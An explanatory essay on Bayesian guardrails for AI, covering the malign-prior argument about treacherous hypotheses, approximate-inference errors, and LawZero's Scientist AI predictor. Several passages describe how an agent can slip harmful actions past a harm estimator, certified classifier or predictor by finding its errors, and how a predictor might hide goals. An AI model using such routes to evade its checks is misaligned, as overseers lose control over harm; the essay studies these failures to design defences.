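A hypothesis that matches the truth except for predicting that a reactor will explode next Tuesday has to describe that exception as well as the truth, so a simplicity prior gives it less weight than the truth. In a 2016 blog post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that some misleading hypotheses might have more weight than the truth, because they contain intelligent agents who choose when to mislead.

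Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) restates the argument with rough numbers. The Solomonoff prior does not penalise running time, so a very short program can simulate a whole universe for a very long time. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A program containing the rules, a starting pattern and an instruction to read out one cell might take 16 bytes. Xu suggests that a program for a universe that produces intelligent life would take 10 to 1,000 bytes.

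The inhabitants of such a universe might discover that their physics is simple. They could infer that anyone elsewhere who uses the Solomonoff prior gives their universe some weight, and that controlling the cell being read out means controlling a prediction. To gain influence, they would work out where people use the prior for important decisions and reproduce the data those people see. In the reactor example, their program would match the plant's log for years and then, on a day they chose, predict that a dangerous action was safe.

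The change of behaviour adds nothing to the program's length because it follows from the inhabitants' goals. An honest program has to describe our universe and also pick out one particular sensor in it, which takes a lot of information. The inhabitants can concentrate on the data streams that matter to them. Xu guesses that they would care about only one in a million to one in a billion versions of the prior, and one in a thousand decisions. Under these guesses, concentrating multiplies their weight in the decisions they care about by between a billion and a trillion.

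If the honest program and the inhabitants' program have predicted the same log, the ratio of their credences is still the ratio of their priors. Which program gets more credence therefore depends on their lengths, and we cannot use the plant's records to decide between them.

### How much weight such hypotheses would get

Cohen objects that the inhabitants could not know how to influence the output. They cannot observe the rule that produces it, because that rule has no effect inside their universe. In the comments on *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, Cohen gives the example of a machine with 80 output instructions, each of which may write 0, write 1 or do nothing. That makes 3⁸⁰ possible rules, or about 10³⁸, and intelligence does not help anyone guess which one applies.

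Christiano replied that the inhabitants could use many channels at once, such as by arranging star-sized clumps of matter or controlling the most energetic collisions in their universe. He added that an honest program also needs a complicated rule to read the data from one hard drive on Earth, and that if the inhabitants attempt this with a probability of only 1 per cent, that adds only 7 bits. Cohen answered that the story requires many such concessions, each of which assumes that the inhabitants act unreasonably, so the bits add up. Christiano is right that only the comparison with the honest program matters, but neither of them calculates the two lengths, and a difference of a few dozen bits could settle the dispute.

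Another doubt concerns computing power. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* argues that the inhabitants would have to understand the prior well enough to control it with less computation than its users need to apply it. A commenter replied that such differences in computation are common, because algorithms for the same problem vary greatly in efficiency. A *speed prior*, which also penalises running time, would reduce the weight of long simulations. Xu cites a counterargument by the researcher Evan Hubinger that a fast program can still run slower programs inside it, and that these might be malign.

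No real system can run Solomonoff induction either. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Wyeth, a sceptic, takes the argument more seriously than before but still has many reservations. Wyeth points out that Solomonoff induction ignores the fact that it runs on a computer in the world it predicts, and that an attacker might be able to exploit this error. A commenter on the post adds that the argument may or may not apply to the approximations that a real robot would use.

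In a review of Xu's essay, Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, argues that the problem could extend to any sufficiently powerful reasoner that prefers simple explanations and whose hypotheses refer directly to its own observations. The argument gives little reason to worry about a controller whose hypotheses describe only pumps and pipes, since none of them contains an agent. It is more worrying for a general-purpose system, whose designers may choose a very large model class to make realizability plausible.

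### Acting only when the leading hypotheses agree

*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* presents a defence that does not require settling the dispute about weights. Cohen and co-authors' imitator asks a person for help when its plausible hypotheses disagree. As long as the true hypothesis is in the plausible set, a misleading one cannot cause a wrong action by itself. Its false prediction conflicts with the true hypothesis, so the imitator becomes likely to ask, and the answer counts against the misleading hypothesis. One question can be enough even if the misleading hypothesis has a million times the credence of the true one.

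A guardrail that uses the highest probability of harm assigned by any hypothesis in the plausible set has a similar advantage, because adding a rival hypothesis that underestimates the danger can lower the average probability but not the maximum.

The defence may require too many questions. Christiano describes a case with *N* hypotheses, one of them true, and *N* decisions. At one decision, all the false hypotheses imply the same catastrophic action. At each of the others, only one false hypothesis implies a different action from the true one. The system cannot tell which kind of decision it faces, so it has to ask every time. It therefore asks *N* questions, which with a uniform prior is the inverse of the true hypothesis's prior probability.

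Another participant in the discussion sketched a rule that needs fewer questions in a simplified setting with two possible answers, where every hypothesis predicts one of them with certainty. Let *m* be an upper limit on the total prior of the malign hypotheses and *p* a lower limit on the prior of the true one. The system discards any hypothesis with a prior below *p*. For each answer, it adds up the priors of the surviving hypotheses that predict it. It acts if all the surviving hypotheses agree or if one answer's total exceeds the other's by more than *m*. Otherwise, it asks.

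When one answer leads by more than *m*, it would still lead if all the malign hypotheses disappeared, so they cannot have decided the outcome. At first, each question eliminates about half of the surviving weight. Once that weight is down to about *m*, each question eliminates at least one hypothesis with a prior of at least *p*. The total number of questions is therefore roughly

log₂(1/*m*) + *m*/*p*

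With *m* = 0.01 and *p* = 0.0001, that is about 107 questions. Under this rule, Christiano's worry is that *m*/*p* could be very large. He thinks that if models are a trillion bits long, an honest one could easily need 100 bits more than an effective treacherous one. The ratio would then be about 10³⁰, and nobody could answer that many questions.

Cohen expects the honest model to be shorter, because a treacherous model has to compute both the truth and when to depart from it. Christiano answers that part of a computation can take longer to describe than the whole, since a short program may generate a long one and then run it. For example, a short program that simulates a universe may produce inhabitants who work out a long and accurate model of our universe. Cohen's view seems natural if the treacherous model is a known model with an exception added, but it is less convincing if the treacherous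 model is a program that finds its model of the world by searching.

Asking for help also has to be safe. Christiano worries that many systems might stop and defer at the same time. Kosoy adds that a system that pauses at every small disagreement between hypotheses would always be paused. If it tolerates some disagreement, it might act on the malign hypotheses when they have far more weight.

If the malign hypotheses have a 100-bit advantage, the credence in the truth stays below about 10⁻³⁰ for as long as they predict correctly, and α must be smaller still to keep the truth in the plausible set. Filtering by credence can eliminate hypotheses that have already made worse predictions, but another decade of ordinary operation would not reduce the malign hypotheses' advantage. The designers would need a better prior or a new kind of observation for which the hypotheses make different predictions.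 Until they have one of these, safety depends on keeping the hypothesis that predicts harm in the set, even though the data do not favour it.

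## What happens when the posterior is only approximated

A guardrail can keep an unlikely but dangerous hypothesis in the plausible set only if it has a good estimate of that hypothesis's credence. The guarantees so far assume exact credences, but the approximate methods that researchers have to use often drop low-credence hypotheses.

### Why exact credences are out of reach

Suppose a neural network predicts how the reactor will behave. Its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so each setting of the weights is a separate hypothesis. A computer can easily multiply one setting's prior by its likelihood, but Bayes' rule also requires adding up these products over every setting, which a computer cannot do. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (Edeling and Coveney, 2026) starts with a network of 2,701 weights. If each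 weight could take only ten values, this network would already have 10²⁷⁰¹ settings. The other networks in the paper have about a million weights or more, and the paper describes full Bayesian inference over a network's weights as computationally infeasible.

### Monte Carlo sampling

*Markov chain Monte Carlo* avoids the sum by comparing two hypotheses at a time. In its simplest form, it starts from one hypothesis, proposes a move to another and divides the new hypothesis's credence by the current one's, which cancels the sum in their denominators. It always accepts a move to a hypothesis with a higher credence, and accepts a move to one with a lower credence with a probability equal to the ratio. For example, it would accept a proposed move from the sound cooling system (A), with a credence of 0.90, to the failing pump (C), with a credence of 0.01, one time in ninety. In the long run, the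 fraction of time the chain spends at each hypothesis equals that hypothesis's credence.

A finite run can miss C by chance. A hundred independent samples all miss it with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, and it takes about 300 to reduce this to 5 per cent. Successive samples in a chain resemble each other, so a real run needs more samples.

The chain can also get stuck near A for the whole run if every path from A to C leads through hypotheses that fit the log very poorly. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, describe the posteriors of neural networks as highly multimodal, meaning they have many separate regions of high credence, and call exploring these regions a core unsolved problem. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, warn that a sampler may never find regions that contain most of the posterior, and that no test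 can rule this out.

Izmailov and co-authors sampled accurately, but drawing 720 samples for a network that classifies small photographs took as much computation as 60 million ordinary training passes through the data. Samplers that need less computation use a small batch of data at each step and skip the accept-or-reject test, which biases the result. Sommer and Rügamer argue that sampling now takes about as long as ordinary training once each chain has a good starting point. They list successes with up to 73 million weights in an image network and 218 million of the 8 billion weights in a Llama 3 language model. Despite this progress, a few thousand samples still provide no information about a hypothesis with a credence of 10⁻¹⁵.

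### Variational inference and ensembles

*Variational inference* replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution *Q*, adjusted to be close to it. A common version gives each weight its own bell curve and ignores correlations between weights. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), this doubles the number of quantities to learn.

The usual measure of closeness is a KL divergence between the two sets of credences:

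Σ *Q*(*h*) · ln [*Q*(*h*) / P(*h* | *D*)]

Each term is weighted by *Q*(*h*), so a hypothesis that *Q* leaves out contributes nothing. If *Q* gives the reactor's hypotheses credences of 0.91, 0.09 and 0, the divergence is only 0.91 × ln(0.91/0.90), or about 0.01. If *Q* and the posterior were swapped, the divergence would be infinite, because *Q* assigns zero to a hypothesis with nonzero posterior probability. But minimising the swapped divergence would require samples from the exact posterior.

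With only three hypotheses, *Q* could match the posterior. A bell curve over a million weights cannot do this if A and C lie in separate regions. Stretching the curve to cover both would also cover the bad hypotheses between them, which adds a penalty far greater than 0.01, so the fitted curve centers on A. *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) confirms that variational inference tends to concentrate on a single region, but in its experiments variational inference still gave better uncertainty estimates overall than Monte Carlo. Monte Carlo is accurate in the long run, but that helps little in a run of practical length.

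An *ensemble* is a group of networks that developers train separately from different random starting points. Averaging their predictions covers several regions, because different runs often end in different ones. But each run moves towards a hypothesis that fits well, and how often runs reach a region depends on how easy it is to find, not on its credence. Ten networks trained on the reactor's log might all end at the hypothesis that the cooling system is sound. Sommer and Rügamer call ensembles a strong baseline, but a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases.

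### Amortised inference and flow networks

*Amortised inference* moves the computation into training. A network learns to output posterior probabilities, or to draw hypotheses from the posterior, so it can answer each new question quickly. Bengio and colleagues consider this a plausible way to make a run-time guardrail computationally practical, and Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, has built a training scheme on it.

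A network's outputs need checking. One common type learns to estimate likelihood ratios from simulated data. *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) reports that such networks are often miscalibrated, even with unlimited new simulations.

A *generative flow network*, or GFlowNet, draws hypotheses by building them step by step, for instance by adding one cause at a time to a diagram of the cooling system. One can picture water flowing from an empty diagram through partial diagrams to complete ones. Training tries to make the flow into each complete hypothesis *h* equal to *R*(*h*), its prior times its likelihood. The total flow *Z* is then the denominator of Bayes' rule, and the network draws each hypothesis with a probability equal to its credence. One way to train it is to require, for every route to a complete hypothesis, that

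*Z* × (product of the forward step probabilities) = *R*(*h*) × (product of the backward step probabilities)

The backward probabilities divide the flow into a hypothesis among the routes that lead there.

If the equation holds on every route, sampling is exact, but training corrects only the routes it visits. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, work out how much this matters. For training on whole routes, their theorem implies that

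sampling error ≤ 2 · √(2 · *K* · *L*)

where the sampling error is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions and *L* is the average training loss. The coverage factor *K* is large if training rarely visits the routes responsible for the remaining error. With a loss of 0.0001 and perfect coverage (*K* = 1), the error is at most 0.028. If *K* is 10,000, the limit is 2.8, and if training never visits one of those routes, there is no limit at all. The developers see *L* but cannot compute *K*.

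The network also chooses most of its own training examples. *Boosted GFlowNets* (2025) describes a loop in which the network samples the regions it already knows, learns more about them and then samples them even more often. *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026) contrasts this with Monte Carlo, which keeps correcting its proposals against the target distribution. With language models, *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (2026) finds that different outputs tend to begin almost identically.

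Younis, Viviano and colleagues, including Bengio (2026), point out in *Mixture of GFlowNets* that a network that samples a region with probability ε needs about 1/ε attempts to reach it, while its training loss may make training look finished. To address this, they train many networks in parallel and assign each its own region. In a genome-design task with 1,024 best solutions, 64 such networks found 39 per cent of them, compared with 31 per cent for independent networks and 20 per cent for networks that shared their updates. Even the best method therefore missed about three in five of the solutions with the highest reward, whereas a hypothesis like C has a low reward.

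Besides omitting some hypotheses, an approximate posterior can give others too much weight. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) warns that many GFlowNets may sample low-reward objects too often without their users noticing. A guardrail with this error would assign too much probability to far-fetched dangers and be overcautious.

### How the error enters the bound

Bengio and co-authors list the effect of approximation errors as an open problem. The derivation below is our own, not theirs.

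Let P̂(*h* | *D*) be the estimated credence of *h*, and suppose that the estimates add up to at most 1. Suppose also that the estimate never understates the credence of the true hypothesis *h*\* by more than a factor *c*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the exact credence never falls below δ · P(*h*\*), so the estimate satisfies

P̂(*h*\* | *D*) ≥ δ · P(*h*\*) / *c* at all times

Any α below the right-hand side keeps the true hypothesis in the plausible set, because the running total of the estimates still cannot exceed 1. Shrinking α by the factor *c* is therefore enough. With δ = 0.05, a prior of 0.1 and estimates that may be ten times too low, α must be below 0.0005 instead of 0.005. Errors about the other hypotheses can make the guardrail more cautious but cannot invalidate the bound.

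An additive error is more dangerous. If the estimate may be too low by as much as *e*, all we know is that

P̂(*h*\* | *D*) ≥ δ · P(*h*\*) − *e*

If *e* is smaller than δ · P(*h*\*), a smaller α still works. If *e* is equal or larger, the estimate for the true hypothesis may be zero, and no positive α can guarantee that it stays in the set. In the same example, the guarantee is lost once *e* reaches 0.005, or about 5 × 10⁻³⁰³ if the true hypothesis takes 1,000 bits to write down.

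Suppose that the reactor's controller estimates credences of 0.91, 0.09 and 0 instead of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, is only 0.01. The effect on the harm estimates is much larger:

| | Exact credences | Estimated credences | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of harm | 0.00518 | 0.000181 | 29-fold |
| Highest probability of harm in the plausible set | 0.5 | 0.001 | 500-fold |

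Probabilities of harm lie between 0 and 1, so the average is wrong by at most the total variation distance between the approximate and exact posteriors. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.01 therefore needs credences with a total error well below 0.01. The maximum has no such bound, because the total error, however small, may fall entirely on the one hypothesis that predicts an explosion.

Designers could protect against zeros by mixing some of the prior back into the estimate. If the prior makes up 5 per cent of the mixture, the truth keeps at least 5 per cent of its initial credence. But so does every false hypothesis, so the guardrail would keep any that started with at least as much credence as the truth, even if the data had refuted it.

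Flattening the credences does less damage. If the controller raises every likelihood to the same power between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule, Jensen's inequality guarantees that the credence in the truth is at least the smaller of its prior and its exact credence, so the original α still works. With a power of one half, C's credence rises from 0.01 to 0.07. But false hypotheses take longer to drop out.

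Even with perfect credences, an incomplete search for the hypothesis in the plausible set that predicts the most harm can understate that harm but not overstate it, because the search covers only part of the set. Sampling hypotheses in proportion to credence times harm would help, since C would then come up in about 97 per cent of draws, but the sampler must still be able to reach C. Bengio and co-authors suggest a learned sampler for this search too, which could miss the same hypotheses as the one that estimated the credences.

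### How good neural uncertainty estimates are

Recent tests suggest that neural networks often estimate uncertainty well for data like those they trained on. In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) compared six methods on artificial data with known true probabilities. All six were reasonably well calibrated on the test sets, meaning that their stated probabilities roughly matched the observed frequencies. But on points far from the training data, none of the four deep-learning methods, two of which were ensembles, consistently reported as much uncertainty as the lack of data warranted. Points similar to the training data dominate the usual overall calibration scores, so a good score can hide this failure. The researchers used only three data sets and caution against generalising from their results.

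Edeling and Coveney's preprint of October 2026 examines uncertainty about the weights themselves. It uses a *Laplace approximation*, a bell curve centred on the weights of one trained network. The curve is narrow in directions where changing the weights quickly worsens the fit, and wide where the data hardly constrain them. To save computation, the method varies the weights only in the few directions that affect the fit most.

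In one test, a network with about a million weights predicted the strength of concrete from 1,030 samples. Edeling and Coveney wanted intervals that contained 90 per cent of the held-out measurements. With the standard Bayesian formula, the intervals contained only about 60 per cent, even with 50 directions. With a formula that averages the training loss over the data instead of summing it, three directions were enough to reach 90 per cent.

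The averaged formula raises the likelihood to the power 1/*N* for *N* observations, which flattens it as in the derivation above. The whole data set then counts as a single observation, so more data of the same kind hardly narrow the uncertainty. In another of their tests, on a simple curve, increasing the training points from 50 to 1,000 left the intervals essentially unchanged. The formula prevents overconfidence, but a guardrail that used it would hardly ever rule out a false hypothesis.

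The method also covers only weights close to those of one trained network, so it would miss a failing pump that corresponds to more distant weights. Wider uncertainty is not always useful. In a network that generates molecules, varying the weights in three directions under the averaged formula reduced valid molecules from 8,692 to 4,435 out of 10,000. Highfield (2026) adds in *How Science Works* that nobody has yet shown that the method detects a chatbot's false statements.

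The quality of an uncertainty estimate also depends on what it is used for. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen methods on data that many people had labelled, so that the spread of labels showed the true uncertainty. It ranked the methods by how well each identified avoidable prediction errors, and also by how well each did other common tasks, such as detecting unfamiliar inputs. Some methods ranked near the top for one task and near the bottom for another. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Jiménez and colleagues, which retrained models on many artificial data sets and found that the uncertainty estimates captured part of the variation between the models but none of their bias. If all the networks in an ensemble share a mistake, their agreement is not evidence of safety.

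Small probabilities are especially hard to check. If a guardrail assigns a 0.001 probability of harm to each of 10,000 actions, about ten of them should cause harm, but anything from four to sixteen would be unsurprising. Adjusting the estimates to fit so few events can make them worse. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (2026) finds that when extreme outcomes are scarce, such an adjustment can improve calibration and still worsen predictions of the most extreme outcomes. The paper does not establish a number of events that is always enough. Even a low average calibration error can be large relative to a small threshold. The 73-million-weight image network in Sommer and Rügamer's comparison had an average calibration error of 0.005, which is good but still half the reactor's threshold.

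Izmailov and co-authors' long sampling runs of 2021 remain a useful reference for how far cheaper methods are from an accurate posterior. They measured the average total variation distance between each method's predictions and those of the long runs, for familiar photographs and for corrupted ones, such as blurred or noisy versions:

| Method | Familiar images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| One long run compared with two others | 0.074 | 0.133 |
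| Best of the cheaper samplers | 0.099 | 0.194 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 0.115 | 0.220 |
| Variational inference | 0.136 | 0.245 |
| Single trained network | 0.190 | 0.334 |

The distance nearly doubled for every method on corrupted images. Even the long runs differed from one another by far more than 0.01, so the table does not support a guarantee at the level of one in a hundred. A yes-or-no question about harm might be easier, since these are distances between probabilities for ten kinds of object. The long runs also classified only 71 per cent of the corrupted images correctly, against 77 per cent for the ensemble, so accurate credences are not enough if the hypotheses generalise badly.

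### Why an agent finds the errors

All these tests measure errors on inputs that the researchers chose. But a guardrail checks actions chosen by an agent, which prefers actions that have a high reward and pass the check. Some of those actions pass only because the estimate is wrong.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 possible changes to the reactor's settings each have a 0.5 probability of causing harm, and the rest are harmless. The estimator classifies every harmless change correctly but misclassifies each dangerous one as harmless with probability 0.01, independently. On average, it classifies 99.99 per cent of all changes correctly. If the agent picked a permitted change at random, the probability of harm would be about 0.00005. But suppose the dangerous changes are the most productive, and the agent picks the most productive change that the guardrail permits. It will then pick a dangerous change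 whenever the estimator has misclassified at least one, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. The probability of harm is therefore 32 per cent, more than six thousand times as high as when the agent picks at random.

The agent can exploit the estimator's errors without intending to deceive or knowing how the estimator works. A wider search makes this worse because it gives the estimator more chances to be wrong. If the agent also learns from the guardrail's rejections, it can get better at finding these errors. Bengio and co-authors note that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to cause errors.

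Measuring the world model's error does not remove the difficulty. Delgrange observes that current estimates often assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored environment, but an agent that changes its policy visits different situations. One alternative, *safe policy improvement*, accepts a new policy only if it is provably no worse than the old one under every plausible model that fits the data. Like the plausible set, this method is cautious, but it requires a lot of data, and existing versions do not scale to general environments.

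### Margins and formal checks

The simplest precaution is a safety margin. If the estimated probability of harm is never less than a fifth of the true one, lowering the threshold from 0.01 to 0.002 guarantees that the true probability stays below 0.01. A margin helps much less with a missing hypothesis. When the controller gives C no credence, its average estimate is 0.000181, so even a threshold of 0.0002 would let the action through. Setting a reliable margin requires knowing how large the error can be for the actions the agent will actually choose, which can't be determined from average test scores.

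Formal verification can check infinitely many inputs at once. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) applied it to guardrail classifiers, networks that read a prompt and score how harmful it is. They trained three, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, to recognise toxic text. Verifying a whole language model gives bounds too loose to be useful, so they verified only the last step, which turns the model's final internal representation of a prompt, a list of numbers *x*, into a score.

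That step computes a weighted sum of the numbers in *x* and converts it to a score between 0 and 1 that rises with the sum. Kezins and co-authors drew a box around the representations of 10,000 toxic prompts. The lowest score in the box is easy to find by setting each number to whichever end of its range adds less to the sum. If that score is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box.

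None of the boxes passed, although all three classifiers had done well in ordinary tests. For each classifier, with one large box or several smaller ones, some points inside scored below the threshold. This does not prove that a toxic prompt can get through. A box also contains empty space, and Kezins and co-authors cannot turn a point in the box back into text, so perhaps no real prompt corresponds to the points that failed.

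They also described the toxic prompts with bell curves, which leave less empty space and give a probability instead of a yes or no. By this measure, the certificates covered 90 per cent for GPT-2, 80 per cent for Llama and 55 per cent for BERT. When they added a margin by lowering BERT's threshold far enough to catch every toxic prompt in the evaluation set, its coverage rose to 100 per cent. A lower threshold also tends to flag more harmless prompts.

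Such a check can reveal a weakness that ordinary tests miss, and its arithmetic is exact. But the 10,000 examples define what counts as toxic, and the language model that produces the representations remains unverified. An agent could therefore get a harmful prompt past a certified classifier if the prompt's representation lies outside the region the researchers checked.

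## Training a predictor towards the posterior: LawZero's Scientist AI

An agent can exploit a harm estimator's accidental errors. A capable estimator might also acquire goals of its own during training and understate the harm of actions that serve them. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, is designing Scientist AI to make this unlikely. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* set out the idea in February 2025. The most developed version is in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which Bengio and colleagues released in June 2026 and revised in July.

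LawZero's researchers attribute hidden goals to how developers train today's language models, which may pick up people's goals by imitating them and then learn from rewards to seek approval. Scientist AI is built around a *predictor*, a network that takes a question and its context and returns a probability. Its training target is the posterior probability given a fixed data set.

### Separating facts from claims

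Before training, software sorts every record into one of two kinds. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. Nearly everything else becomes a *communication act*, which records that a named source said something at a certain time and place. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with pages saying that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would learn to repeat the claim, whereas a predictor trained on communication acts would learn more about the people who make it, without necessarily treating it as true.

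Suppose a contractor reports that the reactor's pump is sound. The system treats the report as a communication act, which is only evidence about the pump's condition. If the contractor would write this report with probability 0.95 when the pump is sound and 0.6 when it is failing, the report lowers the probability of a failing pump from, say, 0.10 to 0.066. If the system instead took the claim as fact, that probability would drop to zero.

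Whether the pump is sound is then a *latent variable*, which the system has to infer because it never observes it directly. Training makes the predictor assign probabilities to such variables, so it is trained on factual questions even in fields where nearly all the data are claims. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to explain the data better than accounts that mention only what people say, because one fact can explain many people's statements. That is plausible for pumps but less clear for an error that every manual has copied from the same source. Bengio and colleagues specify what the sorting software must achieve but do not provide an algorithm for it.

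### Sampling explanations

For harder questions, a second network called the *Explainer* proposes statements that may bear on the answer. The predictor estimates how likely each statement is to be true and averages its answer over the possibilities. For the reactor, the Explainer might propose "the pump is close to seizing". Suppose the predictor gives this a probability of 0.01, and gives harm a probability of 0.5 if it is true and 0.00018 if it is false. The average is

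0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.00018 = 0.00518

which is the reactor's posterior predictive probability of harm.

When there are many statements, the system has to sample combinations of true and false values instead of summing over all of them, so it can miss the failing pump by chance. Both networks also rely on amortised inference, which introduces further errors.

Fornasiere and colleagues argue that nobody needs to trust the Explainer, which they call the generator, because the predictor evaluates everything it proposes. This protects against misleading explanations better than against missing ones. If the Explainer leaves out the pump, the answer reflects the danger only when the predictor accounts for it without prompting.

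### No reward for consequences

Training may penalise the predictor for departing from the posterior, but never for what happens after someone uses its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this *consequence invariance*. It rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results and some practices that look harmless, such as deploying several versions of the predictor and keeping the one with the fewest errors a month later. That version may have made the plant easier to predict, for example by giving alarming estimates that stopped operators from changing anything. Developers may add later observations to the data set for a new training run, but those observations must not affect the current one.

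The formal condition is a symmetry under which swapping two futures that are equally probable under the prior should not change how training proceeds. In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the predictor's published probability of an upward step affects the actual probability. A predictor that satisfied the symmetry could pull the number up at −3 only if it pulled it down equally at 3, so it could not steer the number towards 5, which requires an upward pull at both places. It could still steer towards 0 by pulling up at −3 and down equally at 3, so the protection depends on which outcome a hidden goal would favour.

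The exact posterior has this symmetry, but a half-trained predictor almost certainly does not. Bengio and co-authors therefore require the symmetry only of the training process, and they acknowledge that it is hard to test from outside.

### When the guardrail withholds an answer

Ordinary code around the predictor, called the *scaffold*, decides what to release. Before releasing an answer, it asks the predictor how likely a specified harm is if it releases the answer and if it withholds it. It compares the two probabilities by their log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm by α or more, the scaffold withholds it. (This α is a threshold for risk and has nothing to do with the α that defines the plausible set.)

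Suppose the operator will raise the feed rate only after getting an answer, so that releasing the answer raises the probability of harm from 0.0001 to 0.00518. The log-odds rise by 3.95, so the odds become 52 times as high. A threshold of 0.7 allows the odds to roughly double, so the scaffold would withhold the answer, even though 0.00518 is below the reactor's usual limit of 0.01. The same rule is more lenient when the danger is already high. An answer that raised the probability of harm from 0.10 to 0.18 would add only 0.68 to the log-odds, so the scaffold would release it.

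The comparison also assumes that withholding is the safe choice. That may be true for a change in feed rate, but not when a doctor needs an answer during an emergency.

### Epistemic caution

A guardrail is most dangerous when it is confidently wrong. Bengio and colleagues define confident errors by comparing the predictor with the posterior. For a level ρ (rho) between 0 and 1, the predictor fails on a question if

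- it answers below ρ/2 while the posterior probability is above ρ, or
- it answers above 1 − ρ/2 while the posterior probability is below 1 − ρ.

The predictor has *epistemic caution* at level ρ if the share of such failures among the questions it receives tends to zero as training continues. For example, if ρ = 0.1, an answer of 0.04 is a failure when the posterior probability is 0.2, but not when it is 0.09. An answer of 0.06 is never a failure, because it is not low enough to count as confident.

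The proof uses the fact that every failure involves a gap of more than ρ/2 between the answer and the posterior. Bengio and co-authors assume that the predictor converges to the posterior on the questions it will receive, except for a share of them that tends to zero. Once the gaps on the other questions are smaller than ρ/2, failures can occur only within that share. The result is therefore no stronger than the convergence assumption, which specifies no rate.

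Developers have to choose the level ρ to suit the harm in question. At ρ = 0.01, it would not count as a failure if the predictor answered "one in a million" when the posterior probability was 0.009, which is nine thousand times higher. To certify that the posterior probability of harm is at most one in a million, developers need caution at ρ = 0.000001, and the predictor has to answer below 0.0000005.

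Failures must be about as rare. Suppose the guardrail releases an answer only if the predictor puts the probability of harm below ρ/2, and let ε be the share of all questions on which the predictor fails. Where it does not fail, the posterior probability of harm is at most ρ. Where it fails, that probability could be as high as 1. Averaged over all questions, the posterior probability of harm from released answers is therefore at most

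ρ + ε

If ρ is one in a million and ε is one in a thousand, this limit is about one in a thousand, and nearly all of it comes from ε. Nobody can measure ε directly either, because that would require the exact posterior. Developers could measure it on small problems where they can compute the posterior, but would then have to argue that the result holds for large ones.

In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that people can trust such a system when it expresses high confidence, because it may withhold knowledge but will not lie. The 2026 definition supports a weaker claim. Bengio and co-authors note that after any finite amount of training, the predictor may still be overconfident on some rare questions. An agent trying to get past the guardrail would try to ask those questions.

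### A bound on dangerous predictors

Training starts from a random network and stops before the predictor matches the posterior exactly, so the resulting predictor might be dangerous. Theorem 5.26 bounds the probability of this. A predictor is *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail, rather than withholding every answer, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm over the whole deployment by more than a chosen limit.

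The theorem sorts all possible predictors into narrow bands according to their training loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. It then uses two quantities:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, among randomly initialised networks.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share in any band.

Let ν_t (nu) be the distribution of predictors that training may have produced after *t* steps, and *A* the set of dangerous ones. Then at every step,

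ν_t(*A*) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The proof handles one band at a time. Training multiplies the share of dangerous predictors in a band by at most C_bad, and that share is initially at most R_shell, so after training it is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it has the same bound. If R_shell is three in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, training produces a dangerous predictor with probability at most three in a million.

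This proof takes only a few lines because the theorem assumes a finite C_bad exists, without limiting its size. If C_bad were as large as 1/R_shell, the bound would be 1. Bengio and co-authors acknowledge that nobody can compute either quantity directly in practice.

R_shell is hard even to estimate, because the bands that matter contain predictors with low loss, and randomly sampled networks almost never fall in them. Bengio and co-authors suggest methods from statistical physics for exploring such rare regions. They also propose searching narrow bands for dangerous predictors. This search could refute the claim that R_shell is small if it found many of them, but it could not prove the claim by finding none.

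### How rare dangerous predictors are

The argument that R_shell is small applies to harms that require many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users by sending each of them 100 dangerous messages. This harm occurs only if the guardrail misjudges all 10,000 messages. If one predictor in a hundred misjudges any given message, and these errors are independent, the share of predictors that misjudge all of them is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

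Bengio and co-authors describe this as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. Independence is also unlikely, because the same weights produce every answer. If a single misconception, such as the belief that flattery is harmless, caused all 10,000 errors, the share could be close to one in a hundred.

Their appendix treats the problem geometrically. It represents a predictor's errors as a direction in a space of *d* dimensions, of which *m* matter for the harm. If every direction is equally likely, a fraction *m*/*d* of the total squared error falls on the harmful dimensions on average. The probability that this fraction reaches some higher value *v* is at most

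exp(−(*d*/2) · *D*)

where *D* is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability *v* and one that does so with probability *m*/*d*.

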